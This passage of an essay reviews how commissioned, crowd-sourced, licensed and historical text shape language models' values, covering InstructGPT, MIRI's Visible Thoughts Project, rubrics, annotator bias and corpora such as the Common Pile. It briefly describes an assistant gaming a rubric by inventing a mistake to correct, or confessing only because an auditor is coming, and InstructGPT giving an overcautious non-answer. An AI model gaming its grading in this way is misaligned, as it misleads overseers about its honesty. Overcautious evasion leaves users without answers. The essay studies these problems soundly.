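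The project shows how guidelines can have side effects. OpenAI told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors had favoured cautious answers and that the reward model learned that preference.

InstructGPT's helpfulness also extended beyond its training examples. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, yet the model could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. The researchers showed selected cases and didn't measure how often this worked. The results are encouraging for anyone hoping to teach a disposition from a limited set of situations, but following instructions in another language is very different from acting honestly in an unfamiliar dilemma.

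A year later, *LIMA* (2023) used far fewer examples. Its researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully curated prompts and responses, some of which they wrote themselves, and got competitive answers to a wide range of requests. They warned that making such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. As with PALMS, so small a dataset probably drew out abilities the model already had. The main result concerns answer quality. Because the examples combined selected text with new writing, it doesn't show whether commissioning the text made a difference.

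According to *Llama 2* (2023), much of the third-party supervised fine-tuning data available to Meta for its chat models lacked diversity and quality. Meta therefore bought its own, found that tens of thousands of examples were enough, and stopped at 27,540. It also found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

The Llama 2 researchers also compared 180 of the human answers by hand with answers from the fine-tuned model. The model's answers were often about as good, which suggested that annotators' time might be better spent comparing answers than writing them. This is closer to a test of human authorship than anything in InstructGPT, but the model had learned to write its answers from the human ones, so the comparison can't show that Meta could have done without human writers at the start. The researchers also judged the answers only as writing, and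 didn't train a model on each set to compare how the two behaved. Llama 2's chat models learned from human preferences as well, so their later safety results can't show how the written answers alone affected the models' values.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

InstructGPT's contractors wrote short answers, and many people could do the work after some training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted much longer and more unusual writing. In late 2021 it offered $1.2 million for stories in which the authors wrote out their thinking as they went along.

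MIRI wanted to test whether a model trained on such stories would be easier to understand. The model would write its thoughts before each part of a story, so people could read the plan, change it and see whether the story changed too. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on AI having thoughts people can read, but wanted evidence on whether current systems could work that way. The project was aimed at a way of working more than at a moral value, but it is relevant here because it used commissioned text to try to create a disposition.

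The stories were text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. In MIRI's example, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout. According to the thoughts, the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has found a zombie, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says only that he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Other thoughts concern the plot or facts to remember later.

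Each step was to have about 250 words of thoughts, about 50 words of story, and a short action by the player. A complete "run" would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write one run, and that the full dataset of about 100 runs would contain 30 million words and take about 20 author-years.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs it accepted and $1 million for the next 100. The second sum was for somebody who could organise writers on a large scale, pay them from the money and keep the rest. MIRI said it also wanted to find people who could manage such projects, because it saw its own capacity to carry them out as a bottleneck. Only Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, or people he appointed would decide which runs were good enough. Applicants who wanted support had to write four sample steps: two they thought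 were good, one borderline and one bad. This is a sensible way to check whether a writer has understood a standard.

The design also faced the scientific objection that a model might learn to write plausible thoughts while producing the story by some unrelated process, so reading the thoughts would reveal little about how it worked. The human writers might have the same problem if they wrote the story first and made up the reasons afterwards. Soares acknowledged that the project would not constrain what happened inside the model. MIRI's proposed test, changing the thoughts to see whether the story changes to match, would catch some of these failures.

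MIRI had tried to produce the dataset privately in mid-2021 and made the project public partly because that work was too slow. In January 2022 it released a partial run that met its standard. MIRI paid $5,320 for the run's 266 steps, at $20 a step. In March 2023 it withdrew the $20,000 prizes and cut the rate for new runs to $10 a step, or about $10,000 for a full run. On 31 May 2024 it shut the project down without having obtained the dataset it had planned.

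MIRI's closing notice is a single sentence that doesn't give a reason for the decision or the number of accepted runs. Developers therefore can't tell whether the pay was too low, the standard too strict or the text no longer worth buying. The project never got far enough to test whether such text would change a model, so its outcome isn't evidence against that idea. The outcome does show that a generous budget and a detailed specification don't guarantee delivery. A buyer could reduce the risk by ordering short samples and training on them before paying for texts as long as several novels.

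### From model answers to grading criteria

By 2026 much of the paid work had moved from writing answers to writing criteria for judging them. Dzieza attributes the change to the way models learned to program. Software can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error, but no program can check in the same way whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars having professionals write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for marking an answer.

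In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive discusses why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. Mercor sells rubrics, so Foody has a commercial interest in the claim, but workers describe the same shift. Fowler describes typing rubrics into a database, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes editorial tasks such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

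A rubric for the mistake-reporting brief might give five points for naming the mistake, three for explaining its effect and two for correcting it or telling the user what to do. The model writes an answer, and a person or another model marks it. An answer that names and corrects the mistake but leaves out its effect earns seven points out of ten, or a score of 0.7 in reinforcement learning. Markers could use the same rubric for thousands of answers, but the model would not be trained to reproduce the rubric's wording.

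The change greatly reduces how much human-written prose a model learns from at this stage. It continues a trend that started with InstructGPT, whose contractors wrote answers to some prompts and ranked answers to more than twice as many.

People still write some of the text. On her first project, Katya was one of several hundred people who wrote questions, then ideal answers, then the criteria. Other contractors explain how they reached an ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, much as MIRI wanted its authors to do. One television writer took a commission to write an entire science-fiction screenplay. In Reboot's account, the mathematicians wrote only a small part of each finished text. They found the first wrong line in a model's reasoning and corrected it, and the model continued from there. Three or four corrections were typically enough to produce a sound chain of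 reasoning.

Other teams role-play a workplace and produce a hundred or more files, such as meeting notes and forecasts for an invented mining company. A model may read these files during a task without ever learning to write like them. Counting the words a company bought from contractors would therefore overstate how much human writing shaped how the model writes.

Most of these projects aim to improve professional skill, and the accounts of them don't measure how rubrics affect a model's values. Rubrics still call for care because they reward only what their criteria mention. In the example above, an assistant that invented a mistake and then corrected it could earn all ten points. So could one that confessed because an auditor was coming. A good writer would avoid both replies without being told to, but a rubric has to exclude each one explicitly. Whoever writes the criteria also decides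 what counts as a good answer, so a contractor's views can influence a model even if it is never trained on text the contractor wrote.

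## How writers' own views and habits enter the data

Contractors' work can depart from the brief for four reasons. The developer may have hired mostly people who share one outlook. Writers interpret vague instructions in their own ways. The pay may reward something the brief doesn't ask for. And some writers paste in text from a chatbot. Even if none of this happens, the views of the people who wrote the brief can still slant the data.

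### Who the developer hires

A model can learn the habits of individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed this with BERT, an early language model, and three datasets written by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. A few people wrote most of each dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 writers wrote 24% of the questions.

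When the researchers labelled each question with a code for its writer, BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT also identified questions by the writer who had contributed the most, using only the wording, with a score of 0.8 where 1 is perfect. When the researchers tested it on questions from groups of five writers whose work was not in its training data, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of questions. The same test gave mixed results on the other two datasets.

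To check whether the unfamiliar writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues tested the model on the busiest writers' questions, one writer at a time, then moved a small share of that writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so unfamiliar style had caused much of the difficulty there. Accuracy barely changed in the largest dataset, which had about 400,000 examples.

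These results are old, BERT is tiny by current standards, and the questions had right answers and no moral content. But the same thing could happen with the mistake-reporting brief, in which one text in five shows an assistant that has made no mistake. If a single contractor wrote all of those texts, the model could learn not to report mistakes when a prompt sounds like that contractor, even when it has made one.

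Writers' opinions are harder to trace than their style. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They scored the match on each question as 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of possible answers and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's. For example, if a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first while the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the score is 0.67.

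The table compares two OpenAI models. Davinci is a base model, and text-davinci-003 had also had training on human feedback.

| Group | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every group less well, but the drop was smallest for liberals and smaller for high earners than for low earners. OpenAI's tuned models also leaned towards the views of well-educated people. This roughly fits a model that learned the views of contractors like those who worked on InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion, because OpenAI hasn't published the data behind its commercial models or said who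 produced it. The contractors were also following OpenAI's guidelines, which alone could have caused the shift. And a model that AI21 Labs trained on human feedback still resembled the base models, so this kind of training doesn't always produce the same lean.

A more direct test is to train models on different people's judgements. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'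 ratings, and models trained on women's ratings improved 3.4 points more on toxicity than those trained on men's.

The choice of raters changes the model, though not by much in this experiment. The participants wrote none of the responses, so the result is evidence about human judgement, not human writing. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who hires one person from each demographic category shouldn't expect that person to represent everyone in it.

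### How writers read vague instructions

People disagree partly because they value different things and partly because they understand the words differently. Ali and colleagues gave all their participants definitions of the five qualities to rate, which included toxicity and helpfulness. People who rated the same response still gave different scores in about 85% of cases, although even a one-point difference on the five-point scale counted as disagreement.

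Discussion and practice seem to help people label consistently. In *Value Imprint*, a study of the values in training data, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had five researchers sort examples into seven categories. After several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, the five separately labelled the same 200 examples, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.85. The comparison with the toxicity ratings is loose, since five colleagues sorting texts by category have an easier job than a thousand strangers judging offence. Still, the result suggests that a developer should budget for practice as well as for a longer document.

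Contractors often don't get that practice. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and the respondents include people who rate search results, so the figure may not hold for writers.

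Even the fairly detailed mistake-reporting brief leaves room for interpretation. It requires a confession when the assistant has "good grounds to suspect" a mistake. A former bookkeeper might have the assistant report a rounding difference of two pence, while a former copywriter might not have it mention anything under £100. Both could submit texts that pass review, and the model would learn a mixture of their thresholds that nobody chose. The developer could avoid this by having several people write texts for the same ten situations, comparing the results and adding a rule wherever they differ.

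### What the pay rewards

A contractor whose texts must pass review has a reason to find a formula that works and repeat it. If a reviewer accepts a story about admitting to a wrong exchange rate, the safest next text is a similar story with another currency. Every text might satisfy the brief, but the model would train on the same confession hundreds of times.

Some buyers give most of the work to the writers whose texts most often pass review. Geva and colleagues describe this practice as common, and found that datasets typically had one writer for every 100 to 1,000 examples. It makes sense as quality control for individual texts, but it gives a few people's habits a large influence on the model.

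Low pay and short deadlines add to the pressure. Workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Among those who had a time estimate for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey didn't examine the workers' output, so the effect on training data is an inference. A developer could test it by giving two groups of writers the same brief, paying one group by the hour and the other for each accepted text, and comparing what they submit.

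### Text pasted from a chatbot

When a contractor pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer pays for human writing but gets synthetic data from a model it didn't choose, and that data may carry some of the model's traits.

Researchers began measuring crowd workers' use of language models soon after chatbots became popular. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on another platform, Prolific, did so.

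The researchers then tried to prevent workers from using language models, dividing 720 workers among nine sets of conditions. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told people not to use a language model and also displayed the abstract as an image, so that its text couldn't be copied. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect. The researchers also couldn't rely on workers to admit using a model. There was strong evidence against 31 workers, such as an impossibly quick finish, but only 11 admitted it.

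The pasted summaries were good, keeping 40% of the abstracts' key terms against 31% for the human-written ones. But they were much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6 against 27.1. A reviewer who reads one text at a time would therefore tend to approve the pasted summaries, and would notice how alike they are only by comparing many of them.

Those estimates are three years old and come from a task that suits chatbots, but more recent evidence suggests the problem has persisted. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot text in it. The survey result doesn't show how much of the text came from chatbots, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed it. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that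 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

The 44 researchers who noticed chatbot text mostly recognized it by its style or because workers finished too fast. Only five used detection software. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from chatbot-assisted ones. Six of the researchers kept the suspect text in their data and treated it no differently.

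Rates among professional contractors could be lower, because they have more to lose if dismissed and vendors often monitor their computers. They could also be higher, because the texts take longer to write and today's models write better. Either way, undetected pasting makes it harder to learn whether human authorship matters. Suppose 30% of the "human" texts in a comparison really come from the same chatbot as the machine-written ones. If each text contributes equally to the result, the experiment will show only 70% of the true difference between human and machine writing.

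### The commissioner's own slant

Some biases in contractors' work come from the people who commission it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that biases in crowd workers' writing begin with the instructions, which the dataset's creators design. If the instructions include an example about invoices, writers may well produce many more examples about invoices. The creators' political views can enter the same way, as when Solaiman and Dennison wrote their position statements from a US perspective.

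Journalists have obtained some companies' instructions. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Politico compared two versions of the guidelines for people who label data and rate answers for Apple's models. About 200 of these people work for the vendor TransPerfect in Barcelona. The March 2025 version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and added diversity policies, vaccines and elections to a list of sensitive topics. Apple said claims of a change in its approach were "completely false", but it didn't deny the specific edits. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none of them changed any policy.

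CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the people training its Grok chatbot to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the company's documents, Grok also shouldn't impose an opinion on users or claim both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows that the instructions changed a model's answers. They do show that hiring careful contractors doesn't protect against a slanted brief, because contractors who follow the brief more faithfully pass on more of its slant. Users who might object rarely see the brief.

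### Auditing the values in a dataset

A developer can check finished data for values before training on it. Obi and colleagues published one method, which starts from a list of seven values that they compiled from philosophy and related journals. Their five researchers assigned one value to each of 6,501 examples from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, each ending with a preferred or rejected reply. Two categories about information, "information seeking" and "wisdom and knowledge", made up 68% of the examples, and "justice and human and animal rights" made up 3%.

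They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on about 410,000 examples from three public datasets. Information was the dominant value in all three. In a check of 500 results, the classifier chose the right value 84% of the time. It was weakest on empathy and well-being, which had few training examples.

An audit like this can show which subjects a dataset covers and which it neglects. It can also reveal bad examples, such as one in which a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women and the preferred reply suggested redefining the word "woman" and calling women "Wombo".

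Obi and colleagues filed that example under "civility and tolerance", which points to a weakness in the method. The label names the value at stake in a conversation but doesn't show whether the reply upheld it, so a dataset could score well on civility because it contains many insults. Similarly, one of their examples of "wisdom and knowledge" is a reply that answers "the United States military" when the user had asked which branch of the military is largest.

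The audit also found almost no difference between preferred and rejected replies. "Wisdom and knowledge" accounted for 33.84% of the preferred conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. Each pair repeats the same conversation up to the last reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in long conversations it may never have reached that reply.

That may not be the whole explanation. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used another method, in which a language model classified each response as supportive, opposed or neutral on a topic such as immigration. It too found nearly identical values in the preferred and rejected responses of standard datasets. Training on these pairs did little to change the models' stances, while training on pairs built to differ in stance could change them. For preference data, the difference between the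 preferred and rejected responses matters more than how often each value appears overall.

No audit of text can establish what a model will learn from it. This one also can't identify who introduced a value, because it has no information about the writers. For the mistake-reporting brief, a more useful audit would label only the assistant's replies, record whether each one admits the mistake, grovels or blames the user, and then compare the rates of each behavior across writers.

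### How many writers to hire

Ordering more texts from the same people adds less variety than the word count suggests. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many pupils from a few schools, and they estimate the number of independent answers with a formula that also works for texts:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of texts, m is the number per writer, and r is how similar one writer's texts are on a given trait, such as how much the assistant apologises. It ranges from 0, when a writer's texts are no more alike on that trait than texts by different people, to 1, when they are identical on it.

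If r, the correlation between texts by the same writer, is 0.1, then 2,000 texts from 20 writers (100 each) are equivalent to 2,000 / 10.9, or about 183, independent texts. The same number from 200 writers (10 each) is equivalent to 2,000 / 1.9, or about 1,050. The larger team gives the developer the equivalent of nearly six times as many independent texts for the same amount of writing, but it costs more to recruit and train.

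Extra texts can't make up for a small team. If the 20 writers produced 4,000 texts instead of 2,000, the effective number would rise only to about 191, and it could never pass 200. Uneven workloads reduce the effective number. When writers' shares are unequal, m is calculated by counting, for each text, how many texts its writer produced, then averaging those counts across all the texts. If one of the 20 writers produced 24% of the 2,000 texts (the same share as one writer in OpenBookQA) and the others split the rest equally, m would be 176 and the effective number about 108.

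Chatbot use could cancel the advantage of a large team. Suppose each of the 200 writers pastes three of their ten texts from the same chatbot. The chatbot is then in effect one more writer, with 600 texts, and the effective number of texts drops from about 1,050 to about 103. This estimate assumes that the chatbot's texts are no more alike than one person's.

The value of r here is a guess, but a developer could estimate it from a pilot in which each writer submits several texts. The formula applies to one trait at a time and doesn't predict how well a model will learn, which requires other measures of variety. It also doesn't account for views that the whole team shares. For example, two hundred graduates from one city may write in different styles but agree about what deserves an apology.

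### Wider recruitment and recorded disagreement

Recruiting from more places can reduce the effect of those shared views. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes prompts and ratings collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including representative samples of the British and American populations. A pseudonymous code links each rating to a profile of the participant, so researchers can check whether, for example, older people rated a reply differently. All the participants were English-speaking crowd workers. There were only 20 per country on average, and fewer outside Britain and the US, so the dataset can't represent most of those countries. Participants rated models' replies rather than writing example answers, but a developer could recruit writers and keep records in the same way.

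A developer that recruits more varied contributors has to decide what to do when they disagree. OpenAI's CoVal dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) preserves these disagreements. About 1,000 people from 19 countries saw a series of prompts on contested subjects and ranked four responses to each. Participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

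The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion calls for relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user requests it. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it includes neither of those two. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. A language model also helped rewrite and merge the criteria, which is another way its habits could enter the data.

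To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new responses. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but matched an individual participant's preference only a little over 60% of the time. The researchers didn't train a model on the criteria, so the effect on a model's values is unknown.

Ali and colleagues trained some models on every rating and others on the majority's verdict. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more. But merging ratings leaves only one verdict per response, so the models trained on every rating may have had about three times as much data, which could explain part of the gain. Keeping disagreement makes sense when a brief asks about polygyny, because people hold different values on it. But if two writers disagree about whether the assistant should hide a £412 error, the developer should correct one of them.

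Recording who wrote each text also lets a developer use different writers for the test set and the training set, as Geva and colleagues recommend. For the mistake-reporting brief, a developer could reserve 20 of the 200 writers for the test, in addition to holding back mistakes made with software tools. If the same people wrote both sets, a model might score well because the test's phrasing resembles the training data. Using different writers doesn't prevent this if both groups paste from the same chatbot.

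### Bias in scraped and generated text

Contractors' biases are a reason to prefer another source only if that source is less biased or its biases are easier to find. Scraped text is also biased. Santurkar and colleagues tested base models trained on internet text and found that they best matched the views of Americans who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. The researchers suggest that the models reflect similar pools of online writers, whom no developer selected.

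Text written by a model has a slant too. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small model on two public datasets whose answers came from language models. Training on WildChat raised the share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised the share in favour of immigration by 15 points. The researchers think WildChat had this effect because the chatbot that wrote its answers tended to avoid taking sides.

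None of this shows that contractors are less biased than web authors or models. Showing that would require comparing all three on the same brief. The advantage of contractors is that a developer can find out who they are. For each text, it can record a code for the writer, any relevant background the writer agrees to share, the version of the brief and the time spent. Scraped pages rarely come with such details. A developer can log a generating model's version and instructions, but not the views of the many people whose writing that model learned from. If a model trained on contractors' texts starts to grovel, the developer can check whether the grovelling texts came from a few writers or from an early version of the brief, and replace them before training again.

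## Buying or curating existing text

A developer can use existing text instead of paying writers for new text. It can license an archive from a publisher, usually for a fee, or collect text that anyone may reuse. It can then choose which texts to keep, which to show the model several times, and which to label or rewrite. The licence itself has no effect on the model's values, but these choices can influence them.

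A licence settles who may copy a text and on what terms, whatever values the text expresses. Anyone may use a racist pamphlet from 1890, for example, because its copyright has expired. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text, which they call "ethical data" in the subtitle. "Ethical" here mostly refers to licences and privacy. They acknowledge that many of the older texts fall short of modern ethical standards, and they filter them for toxicity.

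An open licence lets people reuse a text, but it doesn't mean the author agrees with what a model learns from it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models.

One advantage of licensed text for a developer who cares about values is that its origin is usually recorded. Most documents in Common Corpus come with a source and a licence, and many with a date, so a developer can leave out a collection or a period. But the records can be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which somebody reposts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. For this reason they left out YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, both of which Langlais and colleagues used.

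### The Common Pile

The Common Pile is a collection of about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues accepted a text only if it was in the public domain or its owner let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They avoided text generated by language models, because nobody has established who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. People therefore wrote almost all of the Common Pile, but hardly any of it to train models. The main exception is a set of research datasets for tasks such as question answering, which made up about 0.5% of the final training mix.

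Filtering cut the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly by removing computer code. To decide how much of each source to use, Kandpal and colleagues then trained a small model on each of the larger sources and tested each model on questions about knowledge and common sense. They repeated text up to six times from sources whose models did well, and used as little as a quarter of the text from sources whose models did badly.

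| Source | Share of the filtered text | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| US patents | 36% | 4% |
| Research papers and abstracts | 19% | 34% |
| Computer code | 14% | 13% |
| Out-of-copyright books | 7% | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites | 5% | 13% |
| US court decisions | 4% | 2% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 9% |
| Wikipedia and related sites | 3% | 9% |

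A developer can thus greatly change a model's training data without commissioning any new text. These shares were meant to raise test scores. A developer could use the same method for values by testing each small model for honesty, although models with 1.7 billion parameters might be too weak for the results to be meaningful.

Kandpal and colleagues used the Common Pile to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model averaged 54.7 across 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, while five models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5. The two-trillion-token model averaged 57.4, compared with 55.8 for Llama 2 and 58.8 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. Both Comma models were weak at HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday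 scenes. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile contains too few personal blogs and too little text about hobbies and sport.

Respecting licences therefore reduced ability only slightly at this small scale. Qwen3, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3. The comparison doesn't show whether commissioned text or human authorship matters, because people wrote most of the text on both sides and wrote it for other reasons. It also doesn't measure values. The closest of the 11 tests covers people's motives and reactions in social situations. The first Comma model scored slightly higher on it than its five rivals, but a model can understand such situations and still behave badly in them.

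### Which texts have a clear licence

Choosing text by licence also affects what kinds of writing a model learns from. Cultural works, mainly old books and newspapers, make up 44% of Common Corpus. Government, legal and financial documents make up 20%, and science and code 14% each. Less than 4% comes from its web collection. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) gathers 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources. News, mostly from historical newspapers, makes up 47% of it, and books and other cultural texts 35%. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its Danish collection has a disproportionate amount of legal text and little social media.

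Public-domain and openly licensed text overrepresents government documents, scientific papers and old books, mostly for legal reasons. Governments often publish without copyright, many scientists have to publish under open licences, and copyright expires with age, but people rarely attach a licence to a message to a friend. If the character-selection hypothesis is right, a model trained on such a corpus would assign unusually high probability to characters like patent attorneys and Victorian editors, and less to ordinary modern people. This is a guess, and tests of knowledge and coding can't confirm it.

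Librarians' choices also shape a corpus. One digital library supplied 79% of the text in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, so the corpus has the same gaps as that library's collection.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, measured how much harmful material the older texts contain. They had the language model Llama 3.1 rate two million samples from 13 of Common Corpus's cultural collections. It scored each sample from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice: by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of samples scored above 0. Scores for violence were higher, but the model tended to flag any description of a violent event.

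By this measure, openly prejudiced passages are a small part of old writing. The measure is rough because Arnett and colleagues had only 15 human-rated passages to check the model against, and they deliberately made the top score hard to reach. Even a small share could be a lot of text, since one per cent of the cultural works in Common Corpus would be nearly 9 billion tokens, about 3,000 times as much as the dataset that Claude wrote from Anthropic's constitution.

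These figures describe the texts, but hardly anyone has measured the dispositions of models trained on them. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and tested them on grammar, story endings, and cause and effect.

### Models trained only on old text

If the choice of training text affects a model's values, the effect should be easiest to see in models trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, and compared the two on knowledge, language and arithmetic. They warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend users, but they give no figures for its attitudes. Asking both models the same opinion-poll questions would be a good test of how much the choice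 of corpus affects a model's values.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It maps how a model trained on nineteenth-century text represents 50 terms related to civilisation and empire. "Progress" falls close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it falls close to "improvement" and "machine". The evidence is indirect because a model could associate progress with conquest without recommending conquest. Such maps also distort distances, because they squeeze many dimensions into two.

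In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predicted that model's verdicts on morally contested situations. People tend to believe that morals have declined over time. Participants who talked to talkie moved further from that belief than those who talked to GPT-5.5, perhaps because talkie's verdicts were worse than they had expected of 1930. But the experiment measured the participants' views, and the two models differ in size and fluency as well as in period.

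Talkie's conversation is also partly modern. Levine and colleagues first used existing text from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks to teach it to answer questions, whereas developers often pay writers for this material. They then had one Claude model judge its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They say this kind of training inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier version spoke in listicles afterwards.

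Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep modern influence out. They built 1,000 example answers from passages published before 1913, and rejected any answer with a word that was neither in its passage nor on a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". But one modern model wrote the questions and another ranked the candidate answers, so modern taste could affect which answers were kept. They say later social values may have leaked into their model. Such leaks are hard to find because somebody has to prompt the model for particular responses and judge them.

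Adjusting a modern model would be a cheaper way to get an old point of view. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose didn't make it write in period style. Fine-tuning produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period prose. The study concerns style, but if values behave the same way, the pretraining text would leave traces that a modest amount of later training doesn't remove.

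### Searching for a rare behaviour

A developer who wants a model to have a particular disposition could search existing text for examples of it. For the mistake-reporting brief, the Common Pile looks promising because it includes about 23 million discussion threads from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In some of these threads, someone presumably admits an error that nobody else had noticed.

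The difficulty is that such threads are rare. Let p be the share of threads that fit the brief, t the share of fitting threads that a classifier recognises, and f the share of other threads that it accepts by mistake. The share of its selection that really fits is then:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one thread in 10,000 fits, and the classifier accepts 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would select about 2,200 threads that fit and 230,000 that don't, so less than 1% of its selection would fit. Somebody would have to read through the selection or build a much better classifier.

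The good threads would also be flawed because they concern mistakes in software, which the brief reserves for the test. Newspapers print many corrections on other subjects, but often after a reader complains, and the brief requires mistakes that nobody was about to find. A developer using existing text has to accept the circumstances in which people happened to write, while a brief can specify those circumstances for either a human writer or a model.

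This is an argument for purpose-written text, not a measurement of how it compares with curated text. PALMS doesn't make that comparison either, because it trained its control models on neutral snippets rather than on existing passages chosen for the value they express.

### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Developers more often filter text out. There is good evidence that filtering works when the aim is to keep particular knowledge out of a model.

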